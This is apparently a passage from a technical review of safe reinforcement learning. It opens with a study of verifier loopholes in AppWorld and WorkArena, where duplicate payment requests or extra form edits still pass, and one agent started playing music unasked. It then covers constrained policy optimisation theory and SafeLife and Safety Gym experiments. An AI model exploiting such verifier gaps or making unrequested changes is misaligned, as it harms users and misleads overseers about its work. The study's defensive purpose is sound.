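Benchmarks for software agents often grade a run with a verifier, a program that checks whether the agent completed the task. Developers also use the result as a training reward. In *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, Abrich (2026) tested whether the verifiers in these two benchmarks detect when an agent completes its task but also makes a change nobody requested. AppWorld simulates everyday apps for payments, music and messages. WorkArena consists of browser tasks on ServiceNow, a business platform.

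The method comes from software engineering, where programmers plant faults in a program to see whether its tests catch them:

1. Start from the benchmark's own correct solution to a task.
2. Edit it by hand so that it leaves out work, enters a wrong value or makes an extra change.
3. Carry out the edited run from a fresh starting state.
4. Inspect the stored data with a separate check to see what the run changed.
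5. Call the verifier. A pass counts as a confirmed error only if the separate check has established the unwanted effect.

| Edit | AppWorld: runs | AppWorld: confirmed errors | WorkArena: runs | WorkArena: confirmed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or wrong work | 168 | 0 | 93 | 0 |
| Unrequested change | 48 | 6 | 36 | 36 |

The verifiers were good at checking the task itself. They passed only nine runs with missing work, all in WorkArena, and in each the skipped field already had the right value by default. They rejected all 118 runs that correctly performed a task differing from the requested one in a single detail, such as the amount or recipient.

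In AppWorld, the unrequested change was a repeat of the last action that wrote data. The separate check found that the repeat wrote extra data in 15 of 48 runs. The tests passed six of these 15, as well as all 33 runs with no extra write. The six came from two groups of three similar tasks. In one group, the agent has to request money from colleagues who have not paid for a work dinner. It can send a colleague the same request twice and still pass, because the tests match requests to people but don't count the requests. In the other group, it can add the same song to a queue twice and still pass.

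Abrich repaired both sets of tests by requiring the right number of new records. The repaired versions rejected all six duplicates and accepted the six correct runs. They also accepted all 13 earlier agent runs that the original tests had passed. In one of those 13 runs, the agent had started playing music without being asked, and neither version of the tests detected it.

WorkArena checks for extra changes with a script on the page that sets a flag when the agent edits a field outside the task, but submitting the form loads a new page, which usually erases the flag. When Abrich called the verifier once after submission, it passed all 36 runs in which an extra field had been filled. He had scheduled 84 pairs of edited and correct runs, but 48 gave no usable result because the serial numbers in the task setup did not match or the field could not be edited. The 36 usable pairs cover only 12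 fields on two types of form.

Some agents trigger the verifier after every step, so Abrich also tested that setup. The verifier then detected the extra field whenever the run filled it first, and it detected all four drop-down menus even when the run filled them last. But it gave full reward to all eight runs that filled a text field or a link to another record last, probably because the browser registers such an edit only when the user moves to another field. A version that stored the flag outside the page rejected all 12 edited runs and accepted all 12 correct ones.

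These counts do not measure how often verifiers miss side effects in general. Abrich wrote the edits after reading the verifiers' code. Similar tasks also nearly always receive the same verdict, so the 36 passes are not independent findings. Abrich runs a company that develops tools for checking automated actions, though he has published the code and evidence. Sun (2026), which he cites, found a similar pattern. Three benchmarks' evaluators rejected 100 of 110 harmful changes to stored data, and the ten they missed were all collateral changes.

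A success rate from such a verifier therefore measures task reward and gives some side effects a cost of zero. Three published training methods use AppWorld's 90 training tasks, which include the three payment tasks, and compute their rewards only from the test results. Under these reward formulas, an agent that sends a duplicate request earns the same reward as one that does not, just as the two-route robot would if both routes earned 10, so training neither encourages nor discourages duplicates.

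Among 249 published AppWorld runs that created a payment request, Abrich found 29 that made the same call twice. Six of these left two identical new requests in the database. All 29 failed their tests, so he found no case in which a duplicate had earned an undeserved pass. Nine failed partly because a test required exactly one new request. These runs were not on the tasks that had the loophole.

Language-model judges may not be a good substitute for better tests. In AgentHorizon, a benchmark that Abrich cites, the best judge of harmful side effects correctly identified the mistake in only 24.1% of 232 runs that had them. Comparing all the stored data with the expected result would catch more than counting one type of record, but the comparison would have to ignore timestamps and allow for tasks with several correct outcomes. Abrich trained no agents, but he suggests training one policy on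 the original tests and another on the repaired ones, with equal computing power, and counting the duplicates each makes.

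## Whether gradient training reaches the best safe policy

The usual way to train a policy under a budget is the primal-dual method, which updates the policy and the Lagrange multiplier in turn. When it trains the two-route robot, the averages over training are correct, but the policy never converges. A small change to the method makes the robot's policy converge, and theorems guarantee the same for any problem small enough to write out as a table. Convergence is harder to guarantee for deep networks, because they rarely meet the conditions of those theorems.

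### The method step by step

Each round of training goes as follows:

1. Run the current policy. Estimate its expected reward $J_r$, its expected cost $J_c$ and the slope of each with respect to the policy's parameters $\theta$.
2. Hold the multiplier $\lambda$ fixed and move the parameters uphill on the combined score:
$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta_1\big(\nabla J_r - \lambda \nabla J_c\big)$$
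3. Raise the multiplier if the policy was over the budget $d$ and lower it if the policy was under:
$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \eta_2\,(J_c - d)$$
4. If the multiplier has left its permitted range, move it back to the nearest end. The range starts at 0, and strict feasibility supplies the upper limit.

For the robot, $\theta$ is the log-odds of the shortcut, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and the slope of the combined score is $(2-\lambda)\,p(1-p)$. The factor $p(1-p)$ makes learning very slow when the policy is nearly deterministic. Suppose the multiplier is 0 and the robot takes the shortcut about once in 400 runs, so $\theta = -6$. The slope is then 0.005. If we measure training time as the number of rounds times the step size, the robot needs about 205 units to reach $p = 0.25$.

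The natural policy gradient corrects for this. It divides the slope by the Fisher information, which measures how strongly a change in the parameters changes the action probabilities. For the robot, the Fisher information is also $p(1-p)$, so the corrected slope is $2-\lambda$, and the same change takes 2.5 units of time. Ding and colleagues use this gradient in their primal-dual method. They show that when the policy has a separate parameter for every state and action, the update multiplies each action's probability by an exponential factor and rescales the results to add up to 1. The factor is above 1 for actions that do better than the policy's average on the combined score.

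### Why the robot goes in circles

With very small steps, the robot's training follows two equations, in which a dot marks the rate of change per unit of training time:

$$\dot\theta = 2 - \lambda, \qquad \dot\lambda = p - 0.25$$

Both rates are zero only at $p = 0.25$ and $\lambda = 2$, the best safe policy and its correct multiplier. Now suppose training starts with the correct multiplier but with $p = 0.5$.

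| Shortcut probability | Multiplier | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.00 | The robot is over budget, so the multiplier rises and $p$ starts to fall |
| 0.25 | 2.51 | The penalty is still too high, so $p$ keeps falling |
| 0.08 | 2.00 | The robot is under budget, so the multiplier falls and $p$ starts to rise |
| 0.25 | 1.49 | The penalty is now too low, so $p$ keeps rising |
| 0.50 | 2.00 | The cycle begins again |

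The policy is right twice in every cycle, but each time the multiplier is wrong and pushes the policy away again. To see that this never dies out, measure the distance from the solution by

$$D = 0.25 \ln\frac{0.25}{p} + 0.75 \ln\frac{0.75}{1-p} + \frac{(\lambda-2)^2}{2}$$

The two logarithmic terms are zero at $p = 0.25$ and positive everywhere else. By the two training equations, $D$ changes at the rate

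$$(p-0.25)(2-\lambda) + (\lambda-2)(p-0.25) = 0$$

The distance therefore stays constant, and the pair follows a closed loop around the solution.

The averages are nevertheless exact. Over one full loop, $\theta$ returns to its starting value, so its rate of change, $2-\lambda$, averages zero and the average multiplier is 2. The multiplier also returns to its starting value, so $p - 0.25$ averages zero and the average shortcut probability is 0.25. A mixture of the saved policies earns 8.5 and takes the shortcut on 25% of runs, as the best safe policy does. The last policy, however, may take the shortcut on 8% to 50% of runs, depending on when training stops.

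Real training takes finite steps, so if both updates use the values from the previous round, each step overshoots the curve a little and the loop widens. Small loops last about 14.5 units of training time, or 145 rounds at a step size of 0.1. At that step size, the loop grows by about 15% each time round until the limits on the multiplier stop the growth. A step size of 0.01 cuts the growth to about 1.4% per loop, but each loop takes ten times as many rounds.

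### Damping the oscillation

The circling comes from the flat score at $\lambda = 2$, where every mixture of the two routes is equally good and nothing holds the policy in place. Entropy regularisation removes the tie by adding a small bonus for randomness. The entropy of the robot's policy is $-p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$, which is highest at $p = 0.5$ and zero when the robot always takes the same route. With a bonus of $t$ times the entropy, the policy equation becomes

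$$\dot\theta = 2 - \lambda - t\,\theta$$

The multiplier equation stays the same, so training can still come to rest only at $p = 0.25$. There $\theta = \ln\frac{1}{3} \approx -1.1$, and the policy equation gives $\lambda \approx 2 + 1.1t$. If we measure $D$ from this new resting point, it changes at the rate

$$-t\,(p - 0.25)(\theta + 1.1)$$

The two brackets always have the same sign, because $\theta$ is above −1.1 exactly when $p$ is above 0.25, so the distance shrinks whenever the policy is wrong. At $t = 0.1$, small swings shrink by about half each cycle, and the multiplier settles at 2.11.

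If the robot has only two routes, the bonus doesn't reduce the reward, because the budget alone fixes $p$. If the robot can also stand idle, the bonus leads it to do so occasionally. At $t = 2$, it would idle on about 1.3% of runs and lose 0.11 points. A weaker bonus distorts the policy less but also damps the swings more slowly. The bonus also doesn't work with a budget of 0, because the log-odds would have to reach minus infinity and the multiplier would grow without limit.

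Lu and colleagues regularise the multiplier as well, by shrinking it slightly in every round. For the robot, this gives $\dot\lambda = p - 0.25 - \mu\lambda$, where $\mu$ sets how strongly the multiplier shrinks. At $\mu = 0.01$, training settles at $p \approx 0.27$, a little over budget, so the designer would have to set a slightly tighter budget.

### How fast the theorems promise convergence

An average over training meets the budget because each round over budget adds $\eta_2$ times the excess to the multiplier. If the multiplier starts at 0 and never reaches its upper limit, the excesses over $K$ rounds add up to at most $\lambda_K/\eta_2$, where $\lambda_K$ is the final multiplier, so the average excess is at most $\lambda_K/(\eta_2 K)$. With $\eta_2$ proportional to $1/\sqrt{K}$, this bound shrinks like $1/\sqrt{K}$.

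Ding and colleagues prove that the reward converges at the same speed. With rewards and safety scores between 0 and 1 per step, and a margin of strict feasibility $\xi$, their natural-gradient method guarantees

$$\text{average gap} \le \frac{7}{(1-\gamma)^2\sqrt{K}}, \qquad \text{average violation} \le \frac{2/\xi + 4\xi}{(1-\gamma)^2\sqrt{K}}$$

Halving the error therefore takes four times as many rounds, however many states and actions there are. The constants are so large that at $\gamma = 0.99$, where no policy can earn more than 100, guaranteeing an average gap of 1 point takes 4.9 billion rounds. This is a worst-case bound, and a typical run may need far fewer. For the plain gradient, the proven rate is only $1/K^{1/4}$, with a constant that grows with the numbers of states and actions. That proof also requires the starting policy to earn at least as much reward as the best safe policy.

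These guarantees are for averages, so the circling robot satisfies them. Lu and colleagues prove guarantees for a single final policy instead. Their fastest version with one policy update per round works like this:

1. Start with a multiplier of 0 and train the policy until it is nearly the best one for that multiplier, entropy bonus included.
2. In each round, make one natural-gradient update to the policy and one small update to the multiplier, with both kinds of regularisation.
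3. When the rounds are over, freeze the multiplier and train a fresh policy against it. This is the policy to deploy.

A single policy update per round is enough because the multiplier changes slowly. A policy that is nearly the best response to one multiplier is also nearly the best response to the next, and each update removes part of the remaining error. The multiplier has to change slowly because, in the simplest version of the proof, an update is guaranteed to remove only 0.5% of the error at $\gamma = 0.99$.

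Guarantees are harder to get for one policy than for averages because a weak entropy bonus, which keeps the distortion small, requires a very accurate multiplier. With a bonus of strength $t$, the robot's best response to a fixed multiplier $\lambda$ is to take the shortcut with log-odds $(2-\lambda)/t$. At $t = 0.01$, a multiplier that is too low by 0.01 raises the log-odds by 1, and the robot takes the shortcut on 48% of runs instead of 25%.

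Lu and colleagues compare their rates with those of earlier methods by counting how many gradient evaluations each method needs to bring both errors below $\varepsilon$. Some of the entries, without constants and logarithmic factors, are:

| Method | Evaluations | Increase when the error halves | Needs coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ying and colleagues | $1/\varepsilon^2$ | 4 times | Yes |
| Müller and colleagues | $1/\varepsilon^{10}$ | 1,024 times | No |
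| Lu and colleagues, policy nearly solved in every round | $1/\varepsilon^2$ | 4 times | No |
| Lu and colleagues, one policy update per round | $1/\varepsilon^5$ | 32 times | No |
| The same, after training the first policy thoroughly | $1/\varepsilon^{3.5}$ | 11 times | No |

More policy updates per round bring the rate closer to $1/\varepsilon^2$. With $m$ updates, the exponent of $1/\varepsilon$ is $2 + 3/2^m$, so two updates give 2.75 and three give about 2.4. In theory, a few earlier methods need far fewer evaluations, only about $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$. However, one of these results covers only problems with a single constraint, another holds only when $\varepsilon$ is very small, and a third depends on constants that may be infinite.

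The coverage assumption in the last column requires that training can start in every state with positive probability. A delivery robot would sometimes have to begin its run halfway down the corridor, or in a room where the vase is already broken. Most robots start at their charging station, so removing this assumption is an advance. Lu and colleagues' tests do not show how much removing it helps in practice, because the assumption held anyway. Every state in their two gridworlds, which have 21 and 25 states, was equally likely to be the starting state. Their method converged in both gridworlds without oscillating, and faster than five rival methods.

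### What deep networks lack

The main theorems assume exact slopes, but in practice the algorithm estimates them from a limited number of runs. Ding and colleagues analyse a version that learns from sampled runs. It needs about $1/\varepsilon^4$ runs to reach an error of $\varepsilon$, so halving the error takes 16 times as many. Lu and colleagues allow for errors in the estimated long-run value of each action, but these errors must be small in every state, including those the policy never visits. So even without the coverage assumption, an algorithm that learns from its own runs still needs information about states its policy never visits.

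Exploration is difficult even for the two-route robot. If it takes the shortcut once in 10,000 runs, a batch of 100 runs contains no shortcut 99% of the time. According to the equations, the policy should recover quickly from such a low probability, but an algorithm that samples only detours cannot estimate the shortcut's reward. Wide oscillations make this worse because they repeatedly bring the policy close to choosing only one route.

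The proofs also require a policy class that can express the right policy. For large problems, Lu and colleagues use log-linear policies, in which each action's score is a weighted sum of fixed features. A weighted sum of the same features must also predict the long-run value of every action in every state, with an error of at most about $\varepsilon^4$. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is 0.0001, before constants. The algorithm evaluates a fixed set of state-action pairs chosen to represent the rest, so that it doesn't depend on which states the policy visits. With 100 features, this set may need up to 5,050 pairs. Evaluating them is practical in a simulator that can start from any state, but much less practical in a real house.

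The theorem does not apply to deep networks, because they learn their features during training. Lu and colleagues leave general networks to future work. Ding and colleagues cover general smooth policies, with a result that bounds errors averaged over training. These errors shrink at the usual $1/\sqrt{K}$ rate until they reach a floor that more training does not lower. The floor depends on how well the network can represent the updates it needs.

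### Local optima

Even with exact gradients, training might stop at a local optimum, a policy that no small change can improve although a very different policy does better. Ding and colleagues give an example in which the reward is not a concave function of the policy's parameters and the feasible parameters do not form a convex set, so standard convex optimisation theory does not rule out such local optima. They turn out not to be a problem when the policy has a separate parameter for every state and action. At a fixed multiplier, the combined score defines an ordinary decision process, and gradient methods are known to find the best policy for such a process if training covers its states.

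This protection can fail when the policy class is restricted. Suppose the robot's network outputs a single steering angle, and the budget is 0. The shortcut is straight ahead, the detour is far to the right, and a blank wall is on the left. As the multiplier rises, training turns the robot away from the vase. If it turns left, it ends up facing the wall, where it breaks nothing but earns no reward. A slightly different angle changes neither its reward nor its cost, so training stops, even though the detour would earn 8.

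The robot facing the wall is at what optimisation theory calls a KKT point, after Karush, Kuhn and Tucker. For one budget, a policy is a KKT point if it is feasible and there is a multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$ such that

$$\nabla J_r = \lambda \nabla J_c \qquad \text{and} \qquad \lambda\,(J_c - d) = 0$$

The first equation means that any small policy change that increases reward also increases cost proportionally. Under the second, the multiplier can be positive only if the policy uses its whole budget. Under mild conditions, the best safe policy is a KKT point, but so are many worse policies. Researchers who work with general networks often aim only for a KKT point, because finding the global optimum is NP-hard.

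Uncertainty about the environment can cause training to get stuck at a suboptimal policy, even without a restricted policy class. In the robust version of the problem, the designer has a set of possible environments and judges the policy by the worst of them. *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues, 2024) shows how gradient training on the combined score can then fail. The ordinary problem is manageable because reward and cost can be merged into a single reward in a single environment. This no longer works in the robust version, because reward may be lowest in one environment while cost is highest in another.

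The example from Kitamura and colleagues has two environments and two policies, and each policy takes the same action in every state. Moving from the worse policy towards the better one improves the task score in the first environment but worsens the safety score in the second. The two slopes cancel, so training does not move. The two-route robot also has a zero slope when its multiplier is 2, but every mixture of routes is equally good at that multiplier, whereas in the robust example training is stuck at a strictly worse policy. Kitamura and colleagues prove that the loss in the combined score can be at least $3\gamma/(16(1-\gamma))$, or about 1.7 at $\gamma = 0.9$, where each total lies between 0 and 10. This can happen even when the multiplier is correct and training covers every starting state.

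As a remedy, they proposed the epigraph form, which replaces the multiplier with a target. For the two-route robot, choose a target reward $z$ and look for the policy that maximises the smaller of two numbers, the surplus over the target and the unused budget:

$$\max_p\, \min\big(8 + 2p - z,\;\; 0.25 - p\big)$$

If the result is at least zero, some safe policy reaches the target. At $z = 8$ the result is 0.167, so the designer can raise the target. At $z = 8.6$ it is −0.033, so the target is too high. Repeatedly halving the interval leads to $z = 8.5$, where $p = 0.25$ is the only solution. Each training step follows the slope of whichever number is smaller, so the two slopes are never added and cannot cancel.

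Kitamura and colleagues originally claimed that this always finds a nearly optimal policy in the robust problem. In an erratum, they have since reported that a step in the proof is false, that robust problems can have several local optima, and that finding a nearly optimal policy for the constrained version is NP-hard. They did not withdraw the result about cancelling gradients, so training can still get stuck, and there is no efficient general way to avoid this.

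### Other ways to update the policy

Several algorithms keep the Lagrange multiplier but change how they update it. Reward constrained policy optimization subtracts $\lambda$ times the cost from the reward at every step, then trains on the result as an ordinary reward. The network that estimates long-run value learns fastest, the policy learns more slowly, and the multiplier changes slowest, so the policy has time to adapt to each penalty before the penalty changes. Ding and colleagues list this method among those whose guarantees are local and hold only in the limit of infinite training.

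Updating the multiplier slowly would not by itself stop the two-route robot from alternating between routes. While the multiplier is below 2, a policy that updates quickly moves almost all the way to the shortcut, and above 2 it moves almost all the way to the detour, so the swings get wider. With an entropy bonus, each multiplier has a single best policy, and a slowly updated multiplier can then approach its correct value smoothly.

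Controlled multiplier updates borrow from engineering, where a controller adjusts, say, a heater until a room reaches the right temperature. The ordinary multiplier is the sum of all past excesses over the budget, so it keeps rising until the robot is back within budget, by which time it is too high. A controlled update adds a term for the present excess:

$$\lambda = I + k\,(J_c - d)$$

$I$ is the accumulated sum and $k$ sets the strength of the new term. As soon as the robot's cost starts to return towards its budget, the second term shrinks and the penalty falls. For the robot, the distance $D$, with $I$ in place of $\lambda$, now falls at the rate $k(p-0.25)^2$. At $k = 1$, small swings halve in about half a cycle, and training settles at $p = 0.25$ and $\lambda = 2$ without any entropy bonus. Some versions add a third term that responds to how fast the cost is rising. The drawback of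 damping is that noise in the cost estimate feeds into the multiplier. An estimate of the robot's cost from 100 deliveries is typically off by about 0.04, so with $k = 10$ the multiplier would jump by about 0.4 from one round to the next. Damping also doesn't prevent training from getting stuck in local optima.

Constrained policy optimization (CPO), one of the baselines in the safety-filter tests, approximates reward and cost by straight lines around the current policy in each round, without carrying over a multiplier from the previous round. It takes the step that gains the most reward while keeping the estimated cost within budget, and it limits how far the policy may move because the approximation is accurate only nearby. If the policy is already over budget, the step reduces cost instead. Suppose the budget is 25% and the robot takes the shortcut 20% of the time. The slope of its cost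 is $0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.16$, so the straight-line estimate allows it to raise $\theta$ by $0.05/0.16 \approx 0.31$. Because the true curve bends upwards, the robot then takes the shortcut 25.5% of the time, slightly over budget. The next step brings it back to almost exactly 25%, and the policy does not circle around the budget.

That small overshoot is what safe gradient flow tries to prevent. Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025), in *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning*, want training to hold a safe policy whenever somebody stops it. In each round, they choose the step $\Delta$ that maximises

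$$\nabla J_r \cdot \Delta - \frac{\|\Delta\|^2}{2h} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \alpha h\,(J_c - d) + \nabla J_c \cdot \Delta + \frac{\|\Delta\|^2}{2h} \le 0$$

Here $h$ is the step size and $\alpha$ sets how quickly the policy may approach the budget. The argument for safety is short:

1. If $h$ is small enough, the curvature of the cost can add at most $\|\Delta\|^2/2h$ to the straight-line estimate. The new cost is therefore at most $J_c + \nabla J_c \cdot \Delta + \|\Delta\|^2/2h$.
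2. By the constraint, the last two terms together are at most $-\alpha h(J_c - d)$.
3. The new cost minus the budget is then at most $(1-\alpha h)(J_c - d)$. If the old policy was within the budget, this is zero or negative, so the new policy is too.

With $\alpha = 1$ and $h = 0.5$, a robot at 20% may use up at most half of its remaining margin, and it moves to 21.6%. It keeps approaching 25% from below and never crosses it. The update has the same form as a primal-dual step, but the algorithm recalculates the multiplier and the step size from the current slopes in every round, so no accumulated penalty can carry the policy past the solution.

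Mestres and colleagues compared the methods on two simulated robots, one that could move in any direction and one that had to steer like a car. Each robot had to reach a target among five obstacles. Each entry gives the average reward late in training and the share of policies during training that met the safety limit.

| Method | Free-moving robot | Steered robot |
|---|---|---|
| Primal-dual, multiplier starting at 0 | −53.0 (27% safe) | −60.5 (2%) |
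| Primal-dual, multiplier starting at 4 | −55.5 (85%) | −60.7 (83%) |
| CPO | −41.3 (99.9%) | −61.5 (99.7%) |
| Safe gradient flow | −40.0 (99.96%) | −48.0 (99.8%) |

Safe gradient flow did best on both measures, but the comparison is probably unfair to the primal-dual method. Its multiplier had a step size of 0.001, so a constant violation of 1 would take 1,000 rounds to raise it by 1, and the free-moving robot trained for only 1,500 rounds. A faster or controlled multiplier might have done much better. The comparison between safe gradient flow and CPO is more informative, and it shows only a tiny difference in safety.

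The safety argument assumes exact slopes, so when slopes are estimated from sampled runs, it holds only with high probability. The number of runs needed for a given confidence grows as the policy approaches its budget, because a smaller estimation error can then push it over. To be 95% confident that all 1,500 updates are safe, a robot at 24% would need hundreds of thousands of deliveries before a single update, according to the formula. In the simulations, 100 runs per update were enough for the free-moving robot, and with only 10, under 0.4% of its policies were unsafe. The formula therefore seems to greatly overestimate the runs needed, at least for this task.

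A later version, *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Anytime Safety Guarantees via Robust Safe Gradient Flow*, needs fewer new runs because it reuses runs from earlier policies. It weights each old run by how much more or less probable the run is under the current policy than under the policy that produced it. This requires every policy to give every action at least some minimum probability. If that minimum is 0.1, the weight of a ten-step run could be as high as ten billion, so one unusual run might dominate the estimate. The method also cannot meet a budget that requires a harmful action's probability to be below the minimum. In return, the later version proves that training converges to the set of KKT points with probability 1, whereas the earlier version proved only that training comes close to a KKT point.

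Neither version guarantees the best safe policy, since a robot facing the wall would satisfy the theorem. Both guarantees also apply only once the policy is safe or close to safe. For the free-moving robot, Mestres and colleagues built a safe starting policy by hand that moves away from every obstacle. For the steered robot, the only safe policy they had was to stand still, so they started from a random policy that was usually unsafe and let the algorithm make it safe.

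## Experiments in simulated environments

No theorem guarantees that training a deep network leads to the best safe policy, so researchers train agents in simulators and measure how they behave. In SafeLife, released in 2019, the agent never receives the side-effect score, so it has to learn to be cautious in general. In Safety Gym, also released in 2019, and its successors, the agent trains on an explicit cost and has to keep the total within a budget.

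### SafeLife and its side-effect score

A SafeLife test level is a grid of 26 by 26 cells, each alive or dead, with edges that wrap around. At every step, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell dies if it has fewer than two living neighbours or more than three. The agent can move one cell or change a cell next to it. It earns 3 points for each living cell it adds to a blue goal square and 1 point for each red cell it removes, and it loses the points if those changes are later reversed.

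Green patterns lie among the goals. They persist if nothing touches them, but they are fragile, and they don't affect the task reward. Some levels also contain spawners, which keep creating yellow cells at random.

To score side effects, Wainwright and Eckersley compare the green cells after the agent's run with those in an untouched copy of the level. Their measure is an earth-mover distance, the least work needed to turn one arrangement into the other. Moving one cell by $k$ squares takes work

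$$\tanh(k/5)$$

and adding or removing it takes work 1. If a two-by-two green block ends up one square to the side, only two of its cells have to move, by two squares each, so the score is $2\tanh(0.4) \approx 0.76$. If the block disappears, the score is 4.

The first agents were trained with PPO, either on task reward alone or with a simple penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. The table gives their average results on 100 test levels without spawners. Damage is measured as a share of the maximum the agent could have caused.

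| Penalty weight | Building: task done | Building: green damage | Removing: task done | Removing: green damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48% | 35% | 76% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 48% | 33% | 70% | 21% |
| 1 | 42% | 21% | 70% | 19% |
| 1.5 | 26% | 13% | 49% | 12% |
| 2 | 27% | 13% | 53% | 10% |

Getting better at the task did not make the unpenalized agents safe. Their side effects fell by 30–50% early in training, as they stopped wandering, and then stayed level while task performance kept improving.

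The penalty reduced damage, but each further reduction lowered task completion by more. In the building task, raising the weight from 0 to 1 cut damage by 14 percentage points and task completion by 6. Raising it to 1.5 cut damage by only 8 more points and task completion by another 16. The trade-off curve for optimal policies has the same shape, although these agents were far from optimal.

When the board contained spawners, the penalty caused interference, which is likely when the baseline is the starting state. At a weight of 0.5, agents still completed 70% of the removal task, but they took 988 steps instead of 131, and the disturbance to the yellow patterns rose from 9% to 91%. They destroyed new cells to return the board to its original state. At a weight of 1.5, they completed 1% of the task.

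### Attainable utility in SafeLife

Turner and colleagues replaced this penalty with attainable utility preservation, which penalizes changes in how well the agent could pursue an unrelated goal. Training took five million steps on most tasks:

1. For 100,000 steps, the agent acts at random while a network learns to compress its observations into one number. That number becomes the auxiliary reward.
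2. For the next million steps, a second network learns how much auxiliary reward the agent could still collect after each action.
3. For the remaining 3.9 million steps, a new policy trains on task reward minus the penalty, with a weight that rises from 0.001 to 0.1.

The table compares the resulting agents with agents trained with PPO on task reward alone for the same total number of steps. "Append" tasks involve building and "prune" tasks involve removing.

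| Task | Reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| append-still-easy | Higher | 27.8% |
| prune-still-easy | About equal | About 75% |
| append-still (more green cells) | Lower | 63% |
| append-spawn (with spawners) | 111% | 39% |

An agent with the starting-state penalty caused fewer side effects in prune-still-easy and append-still, where nothing changes unless the agent acts, but it earned less reward. On append-spawn, it usually earned no reward. The advantage of attainable utility is therefore clearest where the world changes by itself. On append-still, where green cells are dense, the cautious agents were slower, taking about 780 steps per level compared with 472 for agents without a penalty.

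The best figure, 27.8%, is probably too favourable. It comes from append-still-easy, the only task on which the researchers tuned their settings. When they repeated the task with the same settings in a separate sweep, the agent earned 98% of the unpenalized agent's reward and caused just over half as many side effects. Each experiment generated its own training levels, and the data suggest that the method's results depend on which levels it trains on.

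The sweep also varied the penalty weight, which was 0.1 by default. At 0.5 the agent became more cautious, and at higher weights, including one no more than ten times the default, it stopped moving entirely. Using four or eight auxiliary rewards instead of one made the results worse, although more auxiliary rewards had helped in the earlier gridworlds. Turner and colleagues could not explain the difference, but they suspect that useful goals are so strongly correlated that protecting one also protects many others.

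The timing fits the suggestion that the penalty acted as a shaping reward. On append-still-easy, the unpenalized agent took two million steps to converge, and the penalized policy caught up after about 1.4 million steps of its own. But faster learning doesn't explain why the penalized policy then earned more, because the unpenalized agent had already stopped improving. The unpenalized agent had presumably settled on a mediocre policy, since DQN did better in the end. An agent that disturbs fewer patterns may also destroy less of its own work, which would raise its reward without any shaping.

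One version used a random summary of the screen as its auxiliary reward, which partly tests what produces the gain. On append-still-easy, it earned no more than the agent with the starting-state penalty, so an arbitrary penalty does not produce the gain. For append-spawn, the paper lists this version among the agents that did extremely poorly, but then contradicts itself by reporting that it matched the full method's reward. Adding the penalty to an agent that has already converged would be a more direct test.

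The main comparison trained agents on sets of eight levels and scored them on the same levels, so they may have memorized where the green cells were. In the sweep, some agents trained on a new level in every episode. Side effects generally rose with the number of levels, but in every setting they stayed below those of the unpenalized agent. With a summary of 16 numbers instead of one, an agent that never saw the same level twice appeared to cut side effects considerably without losing reward. Memorization is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, but the sweep covered only one task.

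### A separate agent for safety

Miret, Majumdar and Wainwright (2020), in *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)*, did test on unseen levels. They train one agent on the task and a second, "safe" agent only to keep side effects low. The task agent then minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \beta\, \text{dist}\big(\pi_{\text{task}}, \pi_{\text{safe}}\big)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ is its ordinary training loss, and the second term grows as the two agents' action probabilities move apart. The safe agent can be reused. A safe agent that had learned on a removal task without spawners could guide a building agent on levels with spawners, and nobody had to measure side effects again during that training.

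On most tasks, the guided agents did about as well as agents with the starting-state penalty. On the removal task with spawners, the penalized agents caused very few side effects because they did very little, while the guided agents learned the task.

The study includes no agent trained on task reward alone, so it does not measure how much reward was lost by training for safety. Miret and colleagues also picked the best policy from each training run by its speed on the same 100 test levels used for the results, which inflates every method's results. They chose their penalty weights by judgement and call for trade-off curves instead.

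### Budgets in Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium

Ray, Achiam and Amodei built Safety Gym at OpenAI. Its simulated robots reach targets, press buttons and push boxes in an arena of obstacles. The cost counts contact with hazards, including vases that the robot must not touch or move. *Safe Exploration Using Bayesian World Models and Log-Barrier Optimization* (2024) takes its cost budget of 25 per episode from their work, and most later comparisons use the same number.

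These benchmarks are an easier test of avoiding side effects than SafeLife, because the designer has already decided which harms count and the agent trains on exactly that measure. However, they do test whether training can meet a stated budget.

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt Safety Gym and added robots and tasks, including tasks that reward speed but set a speed limit. It reports scores for eight constrained algorithms on 26 single-robot tasks. The counts and averages below come from the scores for four of these algorithms, with reward given relative to unconstrained PPO.

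| Algorithm | Navigation: tasks within budget | Navigation: mean reward | Speed: tasks within budget | Speed: mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 0 of 20 | 100% | 0 of 6 | 100% |
| PPO with a Lagrange multiplier (PPO-Lag) | 14 of 20 | 36% | 5 of 6 | 55% |
| PPO with a controlled multiplier | 9 of 20 | 30% | 6 of 6 | 61% |
| TRPO, a relative of PPO, with a multiplier | 8 of 20 | 64% | 4 of 6 | 57% |
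| CPO | 8 of 20 | 67% | 6 of 6 | 54% |

On the speed tasks, PPO-Lag cut cost by 98% and reward by 45%. Some loss of reward was inevitable because the reward depends on moving fast. On the navigation tasks, where the layout is random, CPO and TRPO kept more reward than PPO-Lag but exceeded the cost budget on most tasks.

Ji and colleagues write that every constrained algorithm met the limit on the speed tasks, which is true of the averages over the six tasks. TRPO's average was 0.98 times the limit, but its humanoid robot reached 2.4 times the limit, and the other robots' lower results brought the average down.

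Results depend on the implementation as well as the algorithm. Ji and colleagues ran OpenAI's original Safety Gym code on four navigation tasks. OpenAI's CPO exceeded the budget on all four, by a factor of 2 to 3.7, while its PPO-Lag met the budget on all four. With Ji and colleagues' own code, PPO-Lag met the budget on only two of them. On the humanoid speed task, CPO earned 71% of PPO's reward in one implementation and 5% in another, and both stayed within budget. Such large differences between implementations make small gaps between algorithms hard to interpret.

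### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

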